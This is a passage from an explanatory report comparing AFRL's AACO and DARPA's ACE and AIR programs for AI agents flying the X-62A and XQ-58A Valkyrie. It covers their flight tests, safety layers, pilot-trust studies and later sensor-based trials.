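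It is also unclear whose agents flew those hours. Aviation Week credits all of them to software from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. But DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists the same four as developers for ACE, and AACO flew its own agents. If ACE had logged 17 hours in eight sorties, each would have averaged more than two hours, which seems long for this aircraft. Most likely, the magazine credited the whole campaign's total to ACE's developers. The division is a little less clear for Shield AI, whose staff also contributed to CoRL and may have worked with both programs.

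### The uncrewed flights

The X-62A underwent routine inspections after the campaign, and AACO flew on it again in 2023. AFRL says the agents had flown 10 sorties on the jet by the end of July. About six of those were in December 2022, which leaves about four in the first seven months of 2023. AFRL hasn't said what the agents did on the later flights.

The next aircraft was the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet made by Kratos that costs about $4 million and can take off from a launcher on a trailer. The team first ran hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the aircraft's real equipment to a simulation on the ground. These tests can reveal problems such as a computer that runs the agent too slowly.

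On July 25, 2023, AACO's agents flew the Valkyrie for three hours over the test ranges near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a crewed F-15E alongside. King reports that the flight covered standard aviation and navigation tasks and "safety guardrails". The Air Force also said that an agent had solved a tactically relevant "challenge problem" in the air, but it gave no further details about the tasks, according to The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*.

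On August 22, the agents flew the Valkyrie against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons and mission systems, a term that includes sensors. DefenseScoop's *Latest Valkyrie drone flight test focused on AI-enabled air combat* says the Air Force did not immediately answer questions about which weapons and opponents it had simulated. The flight went further than the one in July because the agents had to fight as well as fly, with nobody aboard to take over.

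### What changes without a pilot

Every safety layer on the X-62A ended with a human taking the controls, but the Valkyrie had no one aboard, so other software or a remote operator had to fly it if the agent failed. A remote operator needs a radio link, which can fail. In May 2023 a ground operator steered the X-62A while it imitated an uncrewed jet that had not been built, and Aviation Week reports that the link dropped out a few times. This did no harm because two people were in the cockpit, but an uncrewed aircraft needs software that can fly it safely until the link returns.

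AFRL said the July flight had proved a "multi-layer safety framework" but didn't list the layers. A sensible design would include a monitor like those described above and a simple backup controller that could, for example, level the wings and circle. If the backup could only make gentle maneuvers, the monitor would have to act earlier than one that hands control to a human pilot.

The Valkyrie also had no VSS to make it handle like a different aircraft. In December 2022, the X-62A imitated an F-16 when AACO's agents flew it. If it did the same on the later sorties, the agents had experienced the Valkyrie's handling only in simulation and ground tests before they flew it.

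Removing the pilot makes some risks more acceptable. Losing a Valkyrie would be expensive, but it wouldn't kill a crew or destroy the only X-62A. Robert Waller, an officer in the squadron that flew the Valkyrie tests, told the November 2022 summit that teams spend a lot of time on safety rules written to protect aircrew and test the vehicle. Autonomy tests use the vehicle mainly to test the software.

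People nearby are still at risk. *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 2024) quotes Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI testing, as saying of the Valkyrie that "we have to give it some space", because it might maneuver differently from a human. In earlier tests, uncrewed jets had also needed elaborate procedures to keep them away from other traffic, whereas the X-62A could take off like any other fighter. The X-62A was therefore better for finding and fixing an agent's mistakes, while the Valkyrie was better for checking that the agent could fly without a human backup.

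### Flights since August 2023

The Air Force has not publicly reported an AACO flight since August 22, 2023. As of February 2026, the newest item under the "AACO" tag on AFRL's website was about the July 2023 flight. The tag omits the August flight, so the lack of newer items is only weak evidence that the program stopped flying.

Both aircraft types have kept flying. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges (2025) reports an exercise in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler reports that the X-62A carried another organization's agent and tested new safety rules in April 2026. Neither announcement mentions AACO. AACO's agents, or agents derived from them, may have flown under another program's name, but the Air Force hasn't said so.

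## How did AFRL's work differ from DARPA's, and what followed each?

The goal of AACO was to build an autopilot that the Air Force could use. DARPA began ACE in 2019 to develop combat AI that pilots could trust and work with, and used dogfighting as the test problem.

| | AACO | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An autopilot for navigation, reconnaissance and combat | Trusted teamwork between pilots and AI |
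| Tasks in December 2022 | Basic flying and navigation, some fights beyond visual range | Dogfights |
| Opponents that month | Simulated | Simulated |
| Developers | AFRL-led team of government staff and contractors | EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Software | Government-owned simulation, training and evaluation tools | Each developer's own agents, on unpublished ownership terms |
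| What the program measured | Differences between simulation and flight | The same, plus pilots' trust and compliance with safety rules |

### Dogfighting as a test of trust

ACE started with dogfights because pilots learn them first. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots must master the basic maneuvers of close combat before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft. ACE's low-risk first step was the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning agent, made by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* points out that the agent had a large advantage because the simulator always gave it its opponent's exact position. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021.

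DARPA envisioned an agent fighting the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. That works only if the pilot trusts the agent about the right amount. A pilot who trusts it too little will keep watching it and neglect the wider battle, and one who trusts it too much may miss a serious mistake.

ACE therefore studied the pilots as well as the agents. Air Force test pilots flew in the University of Iowa's L-29s, which are two-seat jet trainers, while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. According to DARPA, these responses gave researchers clues about whether a pilot trusted the AI. Unlike a questionnaire after landing, the sensors can track a pilot's reactions during a maneuver. But the readings are ambiguous, because hard turns raise a pilot's heart rate whether the pilot or the AI is flying.

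In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a "Trust Capstone" event, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned follow-on flights in the X-62A later that year to study trust calibration. When DARPA announced those flights, it gave no results from the L-29s or the simulators.

By April 2024 officials were using "trust" in a different sense. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said it meant achieving the objectives of a fight while complying with the safety and ethical norms that pilots learn. Engineers can check both from flight data, but the results don't show whether a pilot would feel able to look away.

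AFRL's accounts of AACO do not describe a comparable study of pilots. An AACO official told AFRL that flying the agents was critical for checking how live flight differed from simulation.

### Where the two programs overlapped

The programs shared the X-62A, its safety pilots, its automatic safety system and much of the test team. DARPA also supported AACO, and *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) lists AFRL among ACE's government partners.

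Both programs probably drew on government and company work, although the usual summary is that government engineers built AACO's agents and companies built ACE's. Shield AI staff contributed to CoRL, the training library that AACO very likely used. Search reports that an AI group run jointly by the Air Force and MIT formed a team for ACE in 2022. Within six months it had trained a "liquid time-constant" network, a type of neural network whose speed of response varies with its inputs, to fly live. At least one ACE agent therefore came partly from inside the Air Force.

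The division by distance is looser than headlines suggest, too, since AACO's December flights centered on basic flying and navigation.

Ownership is probably the difference that matters most in practice. The government owned AACO's tools. ACE let DARPA compare several independent approaches, but its developers also have products to sell. Shield AI, for example, markets its AI pilot for many kinds of aircraft. In *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's AI fighter pilot wins 99.9 percent of engagements, but the article doesn't give the opponents or conditions. DARPA may have secured broad rights to the ACE agents, but it hasn't published the terms.

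### ACE's fights against a crewed F-16

ACE's agents made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, about eight of them in the December campaign. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Valpiani told Defense One that engineers could upload changes while the jet was waiting to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent during flight.

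In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human. The agents began with defensive maneuvers, then flew offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600 miles per hour. At that speed they would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the jets were flying at Mach 2, which looks like a rough version of the same figure.

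The safety pilots never had to switch off an agent during the dogfights, according to Kohler. The agents also followed the training rules for mock combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent trained that way could learn to win with turns that would damage a real jet, so the team added limits before flying.

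Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. Hefron did say that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation.

Even a published score would have been hard to interpret, because the agent didn't have to find its opponent. Hefron told The War Zone that ACE had always planned to pass each aircraft's state, such as its position, over a data link between the two. A win would have been impressive, but it would only have shown that the agent could outmaneuver a human whose position it knew, and air combat involves much more than that.

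The flights continued into 2024. By May, Fortune (2024) reported, the X-62A had made about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight.

### Why ACE became better known

Neither program published scores from its flights, so ACE's greater fame is little evidence of whose agents were better. None of the official announcements or press reports explains why ACE is better known, but it had more events that were easy to report. It held a contest in which an AI beat a human pilot, and then flew a real jet against another pilot. The X-62A team's work on ACE was a finalist for the 2023 Collier Trophy, a major American aviation award, and DARPA released a video about the work.

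On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it. Johns Hopkins APL presented the flight as a demonstration of ACE's progress. AFRL's website, by contrast, has only two items tagged AACO.

Some accounts of the aircraft also omit AACO. When the Air Force announced the X-62A's latest upgrade, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing* described it as building on ACE and its dogfight, and did not mention AACO. AACO was probably easier to overlook because its long-range fights were against a simulated opponent, so an observer would see only one jet.

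### DARPA moves beyond visual range

DARPA began planning its own work on combat beyond visual range before AACO's agents flew the X-62A in December 2022, so those flights can't have prompted it. DefenseScoop (2022) reported that DARPA invited proposals on November 21, 2022, for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a program to develop agents for missions with several aircraft.

Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range* puts AIR's value at launch at $70 million. By July 2026 DARPA had invested more than $132 million, according to budget documents cited by the magazine Aerospace America.

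AIR's two technical parts are building fast, accurate simulations that represent uncertainty and improve with more data, and developing agents that can coordinate with each other when information is incomplete or changing. DARPA's *AIR*, the program's official page, says earlier research avoided several of the problems involved, including integrated sensors, larger battles and enemy deception.

Adding aircraft makes the decisions much harder. In a one-on-one fight, each aircraft has only one possible target. With four aircraft on each side, a team can assign targets to its members in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and most are bad because they leave some opponents uncovered. The agents also have to avoid hitting each other and keep track of who has already fired at whom.

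AIR's test aircraft are ordinary fleet F-16s modified under a joint program called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA and the Air Force announced the first AI-controlled flights on July 16, 2026. On the first flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and later took it back to land.

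Although AIR is about long-range combat, the flight tests will start with dogfights. Valpiani, who managed AIR until that month, told Aerospace America that the agents would then fight one-on-one at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Two-against-two fights come next and four-against-four fights last. This is close to how the Air Force trains human pilots, who may need one or two years to become proficient at the last stage. In August, Valpiani's successor, Patrick Highland, said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the program still planned to move from single aircraft to groups.

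DARPA says AIR builds on ACE's methods, and VENOM began under ACE. Trimble reported in *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* that two of ACE's developers, EpiSci and PhysicsAI, were also AIR's first confirmed contractors. DARPA has since declined to name the companies that developed the agents now flying.

AACO's connection to AIR is through its people. DARPA (2026) names Terry Wilson, AACO's manager, as deputy program manager of both AIR and VENOM, and calls the partnership with ACT3 "pivotal" to AIR's long-term success. Wilson's experience with AACO must be useful on AIR, which involves the same kind of combat. But DARPA doesn't mention AACO in either account of AIR, and nobody has reported that AACO's agents or training software passed to the new program.

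### New agents on the X-62A

The X-62A later carried agents from Lockheed Martin. In the fall of 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Skunk Works, the company's advanced projects division, flight-tested agents that tried to evade simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says this was the first time the company's AI had directly controlled the jet.

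The project mainly tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomized simulations could cope with a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin made dozens of agents, and the best moved through increasingly realistic simulators. Participants told Aerospace America that at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights. Each test ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit it, or the aircraft broke a safety limit.

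The participants said the agents' skills had transferred to the real jet. They didn't give a success rate for dodging missiles, but a raw rate would have been misleading because some scenarios were impossible to survive.

Some maneuvers surprised the crew. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. This stayed within its safety limits but lifted the two people aboard out of their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was in the front, called the flight "extremely nauseating".

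Have Remy tested how the agents reacted to a threat, but not whether they could detect one. The missile existed only in software, which sent the aircraft a simulated warning, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the AI "detected" it.

The next project, HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, did test finding a target. A Lockheed Martin agent used live data from an infrared pod under the X-62A to intercept a real T-38 jet trainer 27 times in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the agent locked onto the target itself, whereas humans had done so in the earlier dogfights.

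The Air Force and Lockheed Martin credit both projects to the Test Pilot School and Skunk Works, and no report links either one to AACO or ACT3. The Aviationist mentions AACO only as one of the programs whose agents had flown the jet before. The X-62A can host agents from any organization, so using the same aircraft isn't evidence of shared software.

### What live sensing changes

When AACO's agents fought a simulated opponent, engineers controlled how much information the agents received about its position. With a live sensor, errors in that information come from the equipment, the weather and the target.

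The amount of data changes too. Search notes that fewer than 100 numbers can describe an opponent's state, while real sensors may produce megabits every second. Engineers have to decide how much of that to process before it reaches the agent. Without enough filtering, the agent has to learn to interpret raw data as well as fly, but too much may discard a faint target.

Sensors also lose targets. An infrared sensor, for example, can miss an aircraft that has little contrast with the sky. If an opponent flying at 300 meters per second disappears for ten seconds, it could be anywhere within 3 kilometers of its last known position. An agent that uses only the latest reading would not know where to look, so it needs either a memory or separate software that keeps estimating the target's position.

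Distance is also difficult to judge, because a passive infrared sensor measures direction well but generally can't measure distance directly. An aircraft 20 kilometers away crossing the agent's view at 150 meters per second shifts by about 0.43 degrees per second, and so does one 40 kilometers away crossing at 300 meters per second. The agent can't tell the two apart from direction alone.

The agent can tell a nearer aircraft from a farther one by moving. If it shifts 1 kilometer sideways, the direction to the nearer aircraft changes by an extra 2.9 degrees and the direction to the farther one by only 1.4. But this takes time and may put the agent in a worse position to fight. With live sensors, an agent therefore has to learn to choose maneuvers partly for the information they provide, which it wouldn't need to do if it always received the true position.

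HAVE HEAT showed that an agent could handle at least some of this. It is harder to say how much, because the Air Force and Lockheed Martin haven't disclosed the starting distances, the number of failed attempts, or whether the T-38 tried to escape. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* contrasts the test with the earlier dogfight, in which the two aircraft exchanged data throughout.

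VENOM is meant to go further by giving agents the same sensors and communications that pilots use, though the missiles will still be simulated. Valpiani said in July 2026 that all earlier Air Force and DARPA research on combat AI had used some stand-in for what a pilot experiences. That seems a fair description of AACO's simulated fights, but it was slightly too sweeping, since HAVE HEAT, which the Air Force didn't announce until August, had already used a live sensor and a live target.

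The Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office that invests in test facilities, is paying for a Mission Systems Upgrade that will give the X-62A a PhantomStrike radar from RTX, more computing power and modern data links. The Air Force expects to finish installing the radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 test proposals for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, after planning to pick only three. The article lists AFRL, but not ACT3, among the organizations working on the upgrade.

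The radar will help measure a target's distance by timing how long its signal takes to return. But the signal can also warn the target that it is being tracked, so a future agent may have to decide when knowing the distance is worth the risk of being noticed.
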